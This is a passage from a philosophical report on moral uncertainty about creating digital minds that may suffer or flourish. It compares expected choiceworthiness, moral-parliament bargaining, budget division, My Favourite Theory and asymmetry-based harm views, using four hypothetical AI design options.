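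Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a world that could contain extremely happy digital minds, in which those minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On totalism, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because such a civilisation would be very rich. Presentism has limited stakes, so a small share of resources can satisfy it. But this split would do almost nothing to satisfy the suffering-only view, because if the digital minds suffer at all, 99.99% of the suffering would remain. A compromise with that view would have to change the minds themselves. For example, choosing CAREFUL over SCREENED gives up a third of the value on totalism and removes eight-ninths of the suffering (own arithmetic).

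## Moral parliaments and bargaining

If a totalist and someone who held the suffering-only view had to decide together what to build, they might well settle on CAREFUL, which neither ranks first but both could accept. Some philosophers think a person unsure between the two views should decide similarly, by working out what imaginary representatives of the views would agree to.

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, based on work with Toby Ord. Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom presented this as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. In his example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income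 to research on existential risks.

If the delegates simply voted, a view with 51% of the seats would always get its way. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the parliament actually takes whichever option gets the most. Newberry and Ord (2021) keep this assumption in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Because the delegates think every vote changes the odds, even a large majority has reason to make concessions to a small minority. In one of their cases, a diner has 40% credence that only human welfare matters and divides the rest among three views that object to some or all of the meat on the menu. The largest bloc's first choice is pork pie. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few would rank first but none strongly oppose.

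### Bargaining by formula

This still doesn't tell us which deal the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by borrowing a standard tool from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It requires a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. No party will accept a deal that is worse for it than the disagreement point. Among the remaining deals, the solution is the one with the highest value of

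(gain on totalism)^p × (gain on the suffering-only view)^(1 − p),

where p is the credence in totalism and each gain is the improvement over the disagreement point. The deals can include lotteries between options.

Suppose that if the delegates don't agree, the developer holds a lottery that picks each view's favourite option with probability equal to the developer's credence in that view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point. With credence split 50:50, it is a coin flip between SCREENED and NONE, worth 3,600 on totalism and −900 on the suffering-only view. CAREFUL is worth 4,800 and −200, which is 1,200 and 700 more than the lottery. No other option or lottery has a higher product of the two gains, so CAREFUL is the bargaining solution, whereas SCREENED was best under MEC. The figures for the four options in this section are this report's own arithmetic.

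At 80% credence in totalism, the lottery is worth 5,760 on totalism. CAREFUL is worth less than that, so the totalist delegates would refuse a deal that guaranteed it. The bargaining solution is a 70% chance of SCREENED and a 30% chance of CAREFUL. This is worth 6,480 on totalism and −1,320 on the suffering-only view, which are gains of 720 and 120 over the lottery. MEC would choose SCREENED for certain.

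| Credence in totalism | MEC | Bargaining solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | SCREENED | 87% SCREENED, 13% CAREFUL |
| 80% | SCREENED | 70% SCREENED, 30% CAREFUL |
| 50% | SCREENED | CAREFUL |
| 10% | CAREFUL | 77.5% NONE, 22.5% CAREFUL |

If we apply Newberry and Ord's rule and take whichever option has the largest share, the developer should choose NONE when p is below about 0.18, SCREENED when it is above about 0.70, and CAREFUL in between. Under MEC the thresholds were 0.04 and 0.4. Bargaining gives the suffering-only view more influence than MEC does in this example, since it removes the extra weight that MEC gave totalism because more was at stake on that view.

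Taking the largest share disadvantages minorities, though. At 80% credence in totalism, the suffering-only delegates accept a deal that they think gives a 30% chance of CAREFUL, but the developer then builds SCREENED. Newberry and Ord say their method resists the tyranny of the majority, but it does so only when the majority would rather vote for a compromise.

The bargain depends on CAREFUL being available. Without it, the only serious choices are SCREENED and NONE, since both sides prefer SCREENED to UNSCREENED. Any change in the odds that one view considers an improvement is then worse according to the other, so the delegates have nothing to trade and are left with the disagreement lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a related result: when two views rank two options in opposite orders, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence, even if disagreement would leave each view with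 its worst option.

### Why bargain instead of averaging?

Bargaining's main attraction is that it needs no common scale for the views. If we multiplied every number in the suffering-only row by a thousand, every product of gains would grow by the same factor and the same option would win. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant count this as a major advantage, because many philosophers doubt that we can compare amounts of choiceworthiness across moral views at all.

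Bargaining also limits the influence of an extreme view. When someone had 1% credence in a view that multiplied suffering by 10,000 and the rest in totalism, MEC ruled out even CAREFUL. Under bargaining from the random dictator point, they would build CAREFUL with a probability of roughly 1.1% and SCREENED otherwise. Raising the multiplier to a million would change almost nothing. The same limit applies to totalism. If a developer could make a trillion copies of every design, the numbers in every row would be larger, but the delegates would strike the same deals.

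However, bargaining does take some stakes into account. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish between how much is at stake on one view compared with another, which bargaining ignores, and how much is at stake in one choice compared with other choices on the same view, which it does consider. CAREFUL is a good compromise because it keeps most of SCREENED's value on totalism and avoids most of its harm on the suffering-only view. We can tell this without comparing stakes across the two views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example, in which a third option gives each of two views 70% of the most it could get. Bargaining selects that option at any credence between 30% and 70%, if disagreement would give each view its worst result.

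Newberry and Ord go further and argue that MEC recommends compromises only in a narrow range of cases. That isn't really true here, since MEC recommended CAREFUL over a wide range of credences.

The two rules disagree most when p is low. At 10% credence in totalism, MEC still recommends CAREFUL because far more is at stake under totalism, while bargaining gives CAREFUL less than a one-in-four chance. People who think the two views' stakes can be compared on one scale will object that bargaining ignores the most important fact about the case, and people who think the comparison is meaningless will deny that there is any such fact. I don't see how the bargaining model itself could settle this.

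### What happens if the delegates don't agree?

Real negotiators can usually predict what will happen if talks break down. Moral views don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates and propose picking whichever gives satisfactory results.

One candidate for the disagreement point is doing nothing, which for a developer starting from scratch means creating nobody. The suffering-only delegates would then be worse off under any agreement to create minds that suffer at all, so they could block UNSCREENED, SCREENED and CAREFUL, even with one seat in a thousand. Under MEC, a view with so little credence would need enormous stakes to decide the matter, but here its delegates only need to prefer the disagreement point to every other option.

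If a project is already under way, doing nothing might mean that UNSCREENED goes ahead. Totalist delegates would then refuse anything worth less than 5,400 to them, including CAREFUL and NONE. Even at 99% credence in the suffering-only view, the solution would be a 73% chance of CAREFUL and a 27% chance of SCREENED, whereas MEC would select NONE. The table gives the solutions for five disagreement points.

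| If there is no agreement | Solution at 50% totalism | Solution at 80% totalism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NONE | NONE | NONE |
| Lottery by credence | CAREFUL | 70% SCREENED, 30% CAREFUL |
| Each view gets its worst result, leaving out UNSCREENED | CAREFUL | 40% SCREENED, 60% CAREFUL |
| Each view gets its worst result, counting UNSCREENED | 12.5% SCREENED, 87.5% CAREFUL | SCREENED |
| UNSCREENED goes ahead | SCREENED | SCREENED |

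The third and fourth rows show a further problem. No delegate would vote for UNSCREENED over SCREENED, yet including UNSCREENED on the list changes the solution, because it makes disagreement look worse for the suffering-only view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think an option that every view ranks below some alternative shouldn't affect the choice. In one of their cases, a grant-maker weighing three reasonable applications receives a fourth, to inject rats with a huge number of randomly selected chemicals. The fourth application shouldn't change how he chooses among the other three. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to leave such options out when setting the disagreement point.

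The lottery by credence also passes this test, since it uses only each view's top-ranked option, and it gives neither view a veto. I think that makes it the best of the five, although it isn't well defined when a view ranks several options equal first, as the procreative asymmetry does with SCREENED, CAREFUL and NONE.

### Trading across issues

Bostrom hoped that even a small group of delegates could win on the issues they consider most important by giving way on others. Here, the obvious trade would allow the creation of more AI minds, as totalists want, in return for safeguards against the worst suffering. Whether the delegates would accept depends on the numbers.

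Suppose a project is about to create 900 minds like those in SCREENED, but a fault will leave one in 100 as badly off as the worst minds in UNSCREENED. A safeguard would reduce this to one in 1,000, but it uses so much computing power that only 800 minds could run. The totalist delegates will refuse it, because the expected value on totalism would fall from 6,966 to about 6,379. The suffering-only delegates then offer to support a larger computing budget, enough for 920 minds with the safeguard. Both sides should accept this deal, because it raises the expected value on totalism to about 7,336 and reduces expected suffering from 1,962 units to about 1,857.

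But the range of possible deals is small, because totalists need at least 874 minds to come out ahead and suffering-only delegates will accept at most 972. Every additional mind brings 2 units of ordinary suffering, which soon offsets the suffering the safeguard prevents. Delegates for a lexical view with a threshold of 10 units would be much easier to deal with, because they care first about how many minds cross that threshold. They would accept almost 9,000 minds with the safeguard in place of 900 without it. Offering better safeguards in exchange for more minds is therefore a good offer to people who worry about extreme suffering, but usually a poor one to people who think all suffering counts and happiness doesn't.

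Delegates can also trade over issues other than AI. Even with NONE as the disagreement point, suffering-only delegates would accept SCREENED if the totalists agreed in return to prevent more than 1,800 units of human suffering that they would not otherwise have prevented.

All this assumes that the delegates consider the issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can give a worse result when they don't. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense view, on which the killing matters much more. If she treats the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, each view's delegates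 concede the issue that matters less to them, so she kills nobody and donates to reduce the risk of extinction. With the example's numbers, this combination scores 9 on each view, while the two coin flips average zero (own arithmetic).

The developer could make the same mistake. Suppose they first decide whether to create minds at all, and then choose between SCREENED and CAREFUL. At 50:50, bargaining over each choice separately leads to a coin flip each time. This gives a 50% chance of NONE and a 25% chance of each design, worth 3,000 on totalism and −500 on the suffering-only view. Choosing CAREFUL from the start is better on both views.

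Considering everything together would solve the problem, but Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could plan a lifetime of decisions at once. They recommend using common sense about which decisions to group. That is reasonable, but the answer then depends on a choice that the theory doesn't guide. MEC avoids this difficulty as long as each view evaluates the issues independently. Newberry and Ord also point out that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. With three equal blocs, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

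### Dividing the budget by credence

Other philosophers start from markets instead of parliaments. If you have 60% credence in a view, its representative gets 60% of your money and time to spend or trade as it likes. Harry Lloyd developed this idea in the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), and Michael Plant sketched a less formal version, called internal bargaining, in *Wheeling and dealing* the same year. The idea is attractive partly because it explains why people who can't decide between two causes often give something to both, whereas under MEC they should almost always give everything to one.

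For the developer, the budget might be computing power. Assume that SCREENED and CAREFUL would each use all of it and that either could be built at a smaller scale. If the budget is split 50:50, the totalist representative can create 450 minds of the SCREENED kind, while the suffering-only representative leaves its half idle. As in the lottery, the result is worth 3,600 to the totalist and −900 to the suffering-only view. The suffering-only representative can offer its half to the totalist on condition that the whole budget goes to CAREFUL, and both gain.

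The suffering-only representative should accept that offer only if it has no better use for its half. The deal reduces suffering by 700 units, so if selling its computing power would pay for preventing more than that elsewhere, it should refuse and do that instead. The developer would then create 450 SCREENED minds and spend the rest of the budget on relieving existing suffering, which is quite a natural response to uncertainty between the two views.

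Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case close to this one. Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people even if they will be happy. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If she splits her savings equally between the first two, their effects cancel out. On each view, giving everything to the preferred programme scores 10, giving it to the opposing programme scores −10, and giving it to bed nets scores 3. Giving everything to bed nets is therefore better on both views than splitting the money between the two programmes, and it is also the Nash bargaining solution.

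Plant warns that such deals may fail when credences are lopsided. If one view's representative has £1,000 and the opposing view's has £1, the richer representative might prefer to spend everything on its own cause and accept slight opposition. This shows only that the richer representative won't give up its whole budget. Both would still gain by each moving £1 to the shared cause, since those two pounds would otherwise cancel out (own arithmetic).

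Kaczmarek and colleagues also use the Nash solution, but they don't raise the gains to the power of the credences, because a view's credence already determines its share of the budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula counts credence twice when combined with the lottery. The difference is modest at 80% credence in totalism, where CAREFUL gets 41% of the budget under Kaczmarek and colleagues' method and 30% under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula with the lottery.

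For choices that can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two possibilities. The first is a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals its credence, so someone with 10% credence in pushing would have a 10% chance of having to push. One of the three researchers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Alternatively, the representatives could bargain as if the lottery were real, and the person would then do whatever the lottery made most likely. This is close to Newberry and Ord's device and has the same drawback for minority views.

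Views that are indifferent to the outcome raise a different puzzle. Under MEC, a developer with 90% credence in the procreative asymmetry and 10% in totalism had to create all 900 SCREENED minds. When the computers are divided among the views by credence, the asymmetry's representative controls 90% of them and is indifferent to whether they are used to create minds. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar case about charity and conclude that the person may use the indifferent view's share either way. So the developer could permissibly create anywhere from 90 to 900 minds. Many defenders of the asymmetry would find that much easier to accept than an obligation to create 900.

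Lloyd criticizes Nash bargaining itself. It requires every view to evaluate risky options by their expected value on some scale, and not all moral views do. Lexical views that treat even the smallest chance of the worst suffering as decisive generally can't. Nash bargaining can also penalize caution. In Lloyd's example, a view with 60% credence directs only half the money because it is risk-averse and accepts less to avoid the disagreement lottery. Lloyd replaces Nash's formula with a rule that doesn't require views to evaluate risky options by expected value.

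### Threats and coin flips

A delegate might also try to get a better deal by threatening to do something it considers wrong. At 50:50, the totalists could announce that if they win the disagreement lottery, they will build UNSCREENED instead of SCREENED. Doing so would make the outcome 1,800 units worse for them and 2,000 units worse for their opponents. If the opponents believed the threat, the solution would shift from CAREFUL to a 9% chance of SCREENED and a 91% chance of CAREFUL, raising the value on totalism from 4,800 to 5,025. The suffering-only delegates have no matching threat, because they would choose NONE anyway, and it is already the worst of the four options for totalists.

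The gain from this threat is small, but I find it hard to believe that the right decision could depend on it at all. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that, without a deal, each representative uses its share as its own view recommends. Lloyd's analogy with markets makes me a little less comfortable, because one of his examples of a legitimate trade is paying someone who knows embarrassing things about you to keep quiet, which is close to blackmail.

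Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different objection, that the Nash formula captures the wrong kind of caution because it can rate a gamble between extremes as highly as an option that is safe on every view. For example, an 80% chance of creating all 900 SCREENED minds has the same expected value, on both views, as creating 720 of them for certain, so the formula rates the two as equally good compromises. But most people who want to split their donations between two charities don't want to toss a coin to decide which one gets everything.

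In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of MEC that first puts the views on one scale by equalizing the spread of their values. In the version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which is better. The two methods give very similar results for the four options. If we leave out UNSCREENED and rescale both views so that the gap between best and worst is the same, MEC recommends CAREFUL when credence in totalism is between about 0.14 and 0.73. Bargaining from the lottery and taking the largest share recommended it between 0.18 and 0.70.

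## Reasons not to average the views at all

MEC and bargaining both let every view a person finds credible affect the decision. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. A few say we should act on a single view. Others say the procreative asymmetry doesn't assign values to outcomes, so it can't be averaged with other views.

### Acting on the favourite view

The simplest alternative to averaging is to act on the view one finds most credible, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. A developer who splits their credence between totalism and the suffering-only view would choose NONE if their credence in totalism was below 50% and SCREENED if it was above. They would never choose CAREFUL, because neither view ranks it first.

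Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that this rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing stakes across views. They said its main rivals either need a way to make such comparisons or are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump, in which a series of choices that each seem right leads to a plainly worse result.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds a reason to distrust comparisons of value between moral views. Even if all moral views measured value on one universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism could always recommend the same acts but differ in how much everything matters. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so any division of credence between them is arbitrary.

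The same is true of the suffering-only view, and the division can change what MEC recommends. With credence split evenly between totalism and the suffering-only view, MEC recommended SCREENED. If everything mattered ten times as much on the suffering-only view, MEC would recommend CAREFUL, and at a thousand times as much it would recommend NONE (own arithmetic). My Favourite Theory ignores these differences, as well as a 1% credence in a view that gives suffering 10,000 times the weight.

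The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores too much. Someone with 51% credence in the suffering-only view would have to choose NONE over CAREFUL even if the 500 minds in CAREFUL had only one unit of suffering between them. Gustafsson points out that objections about stakes assume the comparisons that My Favourite Theory avoids. That answer doesn't work here, because we can recognise CAREFUL as a good compromise as bargaining delegates do, without comparing stakes across the two views.

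Another objection is that the favourite can change when we divide a view into versions. Suppose someone has 40% credence in totalism and 20% in each of three suffering-weighted views, with multiples of 6, 10 and 20. On all three, CAREFUL is the best option and SCREENED is worse than NONE. This person is 60% confident that SCREENED is worse than creating nobody, but under My Favourite Theory they should build SCREENED (own arithmetic).

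Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. The views with the three multiples fail this test, since a design with eight units of happiness per unit of suffering would be acceptable at a multiple of 6 but not at 10. Gustafsson replies that if the three views intuitively belong together, there must be some better way of counting theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. He adds that a theory containing an arbitrary number may deserve a disadvantage. But every suffering-weighted view would have that disadvantage, because no multiple is the obvious choice. Totalism and the suffering-only view don't need a multiple, so My Favourite Theory would often follow one of these two extremes.

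Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which the four options can illustrate. Suppose a developer has 50% credence in totalism and 50% in the suffering-only view, and knows that a forthcoming argument will raise one of them to 60%, with each equally likely to be the one raised. Under My Favourite Theory, the developer would build SCREENED if the argument favours totalism and choose NONE if it favours the suffering-only view.

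If totalism is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of 4,320, compared with 4,800 for building CAREFUL whatever the argument shows. If the suffering-only view is true, the plan has a 40% chance of leading to SCREENED and an expected value of −720, compared with −200 for CAREFUL (own arithmetic). So the developer knows in advance that the plan is worse than CAREFUL on both views. They could avoid this by choosing CAREFUL now and sticking to it, but Gustafsson thinks a conscientious person shouldn't ignore new moral evidence.

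He shows that the Borda rule and statistical normalization have the same problem when applied only to the options currently available. MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between views stays fixed, even if that rate is arbitrary. He concludes that MEC might still be the best approach, but leaves open whether it is irrational to be uncertain about morality at all.

Under My Favourite Theory, which follows the view with the most credence, high stakes can't give a view extra influence. But influence is still badly out of proportion to credence, since a view with 51% decides everything even if its only rival has 49%. When credence is spread over many views, the deciding view might have only 10%.

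### Acting on the true view

A more radical position is that what we ought to do depends on which moral view is true, and usually not on our credences in those views. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, and Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, defend this position. They agree that uncertainty about facts matters, so a developer who isn't sure whether a system could suffer should take that risk seriously. But on their view, if totalism is true, the developer should build SCREENED even if they are 90% confident that totalism is false.

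Harman's main argument concerns blame. She imagines Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness. It is poison, but Anne did what she should have done given her beliefs, so she isn't to blame. If moral beliefs worked the same way, someone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman denies this, though she admits that her premise is controversial. On MEC, a developer who was certain that suffering in machines doesn't matter would have no reason to avoid UNSCREENED, and it is hard to believe that their certainty would excuse them for choosing it.

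In another of Harman's cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He recently heard speakers claim that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he has 10% credence in this view. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, MEC implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he obviously should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused out of caution.

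Weatherson focuses on motives. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but might contain arsenic. She shouldn't use it. Martha is nearly certain, and correct, that eating steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks that if she orders one, she is more like Bruce than Carla, even though she seems to be taking a risk similar to Carla's. Bruce is choosing between an art gallery and an evening of video games with friends. He would enjoy the games more. He has some credence in a theory that the higher pleasures of art contribute more to his welfare, but the theory is false and he is right to doubt it.

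Weatherson thinks it is rational for Bruce to play the games. To choose the gallery, Bruce would have to care about his welfare as such, instead of the health, happiness and friendship that make it up. Similarly, Martha would refuse the steak only if she cared more about doing the right thing, whatever that might be, than about the particular things that matter. The philosopher Michael Smith calls this kind of motivation a fetish.

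This argument is less convincing when applied to the developer. Someone who chooses CAREFUL may care directly about the minds' suffering and happiness, and be unsure only about how much their happiness should count. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that taking moral uncertainty into account requires caring about rightness as such, and denies that caring about rightness in this way would be bad. He adds that the quality of a person's motives doesn't settle whether moral uncertainty affects what they should do.

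The case for MEC relied heavily on treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that the two differ because some facts can't be discovered even in principle, whereas moral truths always can. Ignorance of facts can therefore excuse us in a way that ignorance of morality arguably can't. That may be right about blame, but being able to discover the truth in principle doesn't much help a developer who has to decide this year.

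Weatherson admits his position isn't particularly intuitive. It also gives no guidance to someone who wants to do the right thing and doesn't know which view is true. *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* replies to Harman that a theory of moral uncertainty can avoid the implications she objects to. One way would be to use the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, instead of how confident they feel. A developer who dismissed machine suffering without good reason would then have no excuse.

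If Harman and Weatherson are right, a moral view's probability doesn't warrant giving it any influence, so we should drop the complaint that the suffering-only view gets more influence than its probability warrants. That view should decide the matter if it is true and make no difference if it is false, whether our credence in it is 1% or 99%. Harman also points out that the puzzle of how to compare stakes across views would then have no practical importance.

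### The asymmetry as a rule about harm

Many people who accept the procreative asymmetry think of it as a claim about whom we wrong, rather than about how good outcomes are. They think creating a miserable being wrongs that being, while not creating a happy one wrongs nobody.

The Harm Minimization View, as described in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019), makes this idea precise. The harm to someone in an option is how much better off they would have been in the alternative that is best for them, with non-existence counting as zero. We ought to choose the option with the least total harm, summed over everyone who exists in that option.

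Each badly-off mind in UNSCREENED has a welfare of −18 and would have had zero if we hadn't created it, so the total harm is 1,800. NONE contains no harm because nobody in it could have been better off. SCREENED and CAREFUL also contain no harm if they would create different individuals. But if 500 of the minds in SCREENED could have had the lives in CAREFUL instead, each would have been 1.6 units better off, so SCREENED would contain 800 units of harm and be impermissible (own arithmetic). The verdict therefore depends on when two versions of an AI system count as the same individual, which may not have a clear answer.

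It might seem that we could still average this view with others by treating harm as a negative value. However, an option's harm depends on which other options are available, and the view's verdicts can go in a circle. Thomas gives an example with three options:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

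Between options 1 and 2, we ought to choose 2, because it is better for Adam and harms nobody. Between 2 and 3, we ought to choose 3, because Eve and Cain gain 40 units in total and Adam loses only 10. Between 1 and 3, we ought to choose 1, because 3 harms Adam and nobody misses out if Eve and Cain never exist. We could not reach these verdicts by giving each option a single value, because 1 would have to score lower than 2, 2 lower than 3, and 3 lower than 1.

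Thomas doesn't think this refutes the asymmetry. He agrees that "better than" can't go in a circle, but sees no strong objection to "ought to choose" doing so. He suggests that the value of an outcome might be its total welfare, as totalists believe, although value doesn't always create an obligation. Someone who accepted this could agree that SCREENED has the best outcome of the four options and still deny that anyone has to build it.

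### A mind with a 90% chance of a good life

Real developers wouldn't know how each mind's life would go. Suppose we could create one mind with a 90% chance of a life like those in SCREENED, with welfare 8, and a 10% chance of a miserable life, with welfare −18. Its expected welfare is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 (this report's own arithmetic).

The obvious way to extend the Harm Minimization View is to minimize expected harm. Creating the mind has an expected harm of 1.8 and creating nobody has none, so this rule forbids creating it. A smaller chance of misery wouldn't change this. Thomas imagines someone who would have a welfare of 100 unless a tossed coin landed on its edge, in which case she would have −1. Minimizing expected harm rules out creating her, so it also rules out having almost any child, as the simple form of the asymmetry did.

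The problem comes from counting the mind's possible misery but not its possible happiness. If the two can offset each other, the 90:10 mind has a good life in expectation. Thomas proposes that it is permissible, but not obligatory, to create people whose lives would be good in expectation, and wrong to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation. On this principle we may create the mind, and still could if its chance of misery were as high as 30%. Thomas mentions that one could be more cautious, but creating the mind would be permissible even if its possible misery counted three times as much.

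Some other ways of counting possible happiness fail. If we compare expected welfare across options and treat non-existence as zero, a being who will probably not exist seems to lose a great deal compared with an option in which it certainly has a good life. This result is close to totalism. If we instead consider only how well a being's life would go if it existed, a certain life at −10 is preferable to a tiny chance of a life at −11, even though in the second case the being almost certainly never suffers.

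### From one mind to a thousand

Allowing possible happiness to offset possible misery for one mind has consequences for larger groups. Thomas proposes three principles about when two choices are alike. Applied to the 90:10 case, they lead from one mind to UNSCREENED:

1. Multiplying the number of people by a constant makes no difference. If we may create one mind at 90:10, we may create ten that share a single fate, so that either all of them fare well or all fare badly.
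2. Only the odds facing each individual matter, and it makes no difference whether their fates are linked. So we may create ten minds of which exactly one will fare badly, with each equally likely to be the unlucky one.
3. It makes no difference who fares well or badly, provided the numbers are the same. So we may create nine minds that will certainly fare well and one that will certainly fare badly.

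Multiplying by 100 gives UNSCREENED. Anyone who accepts the three principles and would create the 90:10 mind must therefore agree that UNSCREENED is permissible when the only alternative is NONE, even though its score under the simple version of the asymmetry was −1,800.

Many people will want to resist the third step. In the original case, the mind that risked misery also had a good chance of happiness. In UNSCREENED, 100 minds are certain to fare badly, and the happiness that is supposed to make up for this belongs to others. Thomas replies that the difference may only be in how we label people. If we don't know which mind will fare badly, we can describe the same choice using each mind's name or using labels like "the one that fares badly". Under the second description someone is certain to suffer, and neither way of naming people seems privileged. He calls this argument "admittedly suspicious",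 but it is difficult to say exactly what is wrong with it.

Thomas proves that, given the three principles, verdicts about one-person cases determine the verdicts in every other case. He then develops four versions of the asymmetry that satisfy the principles. On all four, the happiness of additional minds can cancel a reason against creating them but can never give a reason to create them. For example, the bad lives in UNSCREENED give a reason of strength 1,800 against choosing it over NONE. The good lives, worth 7,200, are more than enough to cancel that reason, so choosing UNSCREENED is permitted but not required.

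The four versions combine two distinctions. The first concerns choosing between creating a person with a welfare of 1 and a different person with a welfare of 10. On "wide" views we must create the happier one, while on "narrow" views we may create either. The second concerns costs to people who will exist anyway. On "hard" views, adding happy people can't justify making those people worse off on average, but on "soft" views it can, as long as total welfare doesn't fall.

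Verdicts can still form a cycle, so Thomas borrows a method from voting theory. It excludes an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to some alternative and is stronger than any chain leading back. The table applies his formulas to the four options (own arithmetic), assuming that the 900 good lives in UNSCREENED belong to the same minds as those in SCREENED.

| Version of the asymmetry | Permissible if CAREFUL creates different minds | Permissible if CAREFUL creates 500 of the minds in SCREENED |
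| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, soft | NONE, SCREENED, CAREFUL | NONE, SCREENED, CAREFUL |
| Narrow, hard | NONE, SCREENED, CAREFUL | NONE, CAREFUL |
| Wide, soft | NONE, SCREENED, CAREFUL | NONE, SCREENED, CAREFUL |
| Wide, hard | NONE, CAREFUL | NONE, CAREFUL |

UNSCREENED is impermissible on all four versions, because SCREENED avoids the 100 bad lives and leaves the other 900 minds just as well off. The happiness of those 900 can excuse the bad lives only when we can't avoid the bad lives without giving up the good ones.

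### Theories that depend on the choice

Moral actualism offers another explanation of the asymmetry. It holds that only actual people matter, so an act is permissible if its outcome is at least as good for them as that of any alternative. If we create a miserable mind, it becomes actual and we have done badly by it. If we don't create a happy mind, we haven't neglected the interests of any actual mind. Who is actual depends on what we choose, so we can't assign each option a fixed score before choosing.

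Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, describe some known problems with actualism. Suppose our only options are to create one person with an awful life or a different person with an even worse one. If we create the first person, only that person is actual, and the other option would have been better for them because they would never have existed. The same is true if we create the second. So whichever option we choose is wrong, and the one we didn't choose would have been right. The philosopher Daniel Cohen, who defends actualism, responds that wrongness comes in degrees and that we should minimize how wrong we expect our act to be, which favours the less awful life. Campbell and Kaczmarek find it troubling that the person choosing still knows they are doing wrong. Thomas thinks Cohen's account also seems to give the wrong answer in the case of the coin that might land on its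 edge.

Campbell and Kaczmarek's own objection applies to every existing theory on which an act's permissibility depends on whether we perform it. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. If she has no child, her welfare will be 10. If she has a miserable child, the child's welfare will be −1, but having the child will meet her emotional needs and raise her own welfare to 12. If she is cured first, she can have a happy child with a welfare of 10, but the cure will leave her own welfare at 2.

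On moral actualism, it is wrong for Wilma to remain childless, because she would then be the only actual person whose welfare is at stake, and she would have been better off with the miserable child. Having the miserable child is also wrong, because the cure would have helped the child more than it burdened Wilma. So she must take the cure and have a happy child at great sacrifice to herself, which is the kind of obligation the asymmetry was meant to rule out. A company would face the same problem if it could either profit from a miserable AI system or pay heavily to make that system happy.

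Campbell and Kaczmarek construct two new theories that let Wilma remain childless. But both also let her create a child with a hellish life if her only alternative is having no child and creating the child would benefit her slightly. They conclude that no theory of this kind yet captures both halves of the asymmetry. The Harm Minimization View avoids this problem because remaining childless harms only Wilma, and harms her less than a hellish life would harm the child.

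### Influence without an average

Both of Thomas's soft views permit any option that maximizes expected total welfare. Someone divided between totalism and a soft view can therefore build SCREENED without doing wrong on either view. We got the same answer from MEC by treating the asymmetry as a row of zeros, but here we need neither the zeros nor a common scale. Because totalism makes building SCREENED obligatory and the soft view only permits it, any credence in totalism above zero is enough to favor building it.

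The suffering-only view gains influence in the same way, because it makes NONE obligatory and the soft view also permits NONE. If someone has credence in all three views, the soft view doesn't change the conflict between totalism and the suffering-only view. A defender of the asymmetry might object that being free not to create happy minds is itself morally important, and that a small credence in totalism shouldn't take that freedom away. The objection is to letting obligations override permissions, so changing how much is at stake on each view wouldn't answer it.

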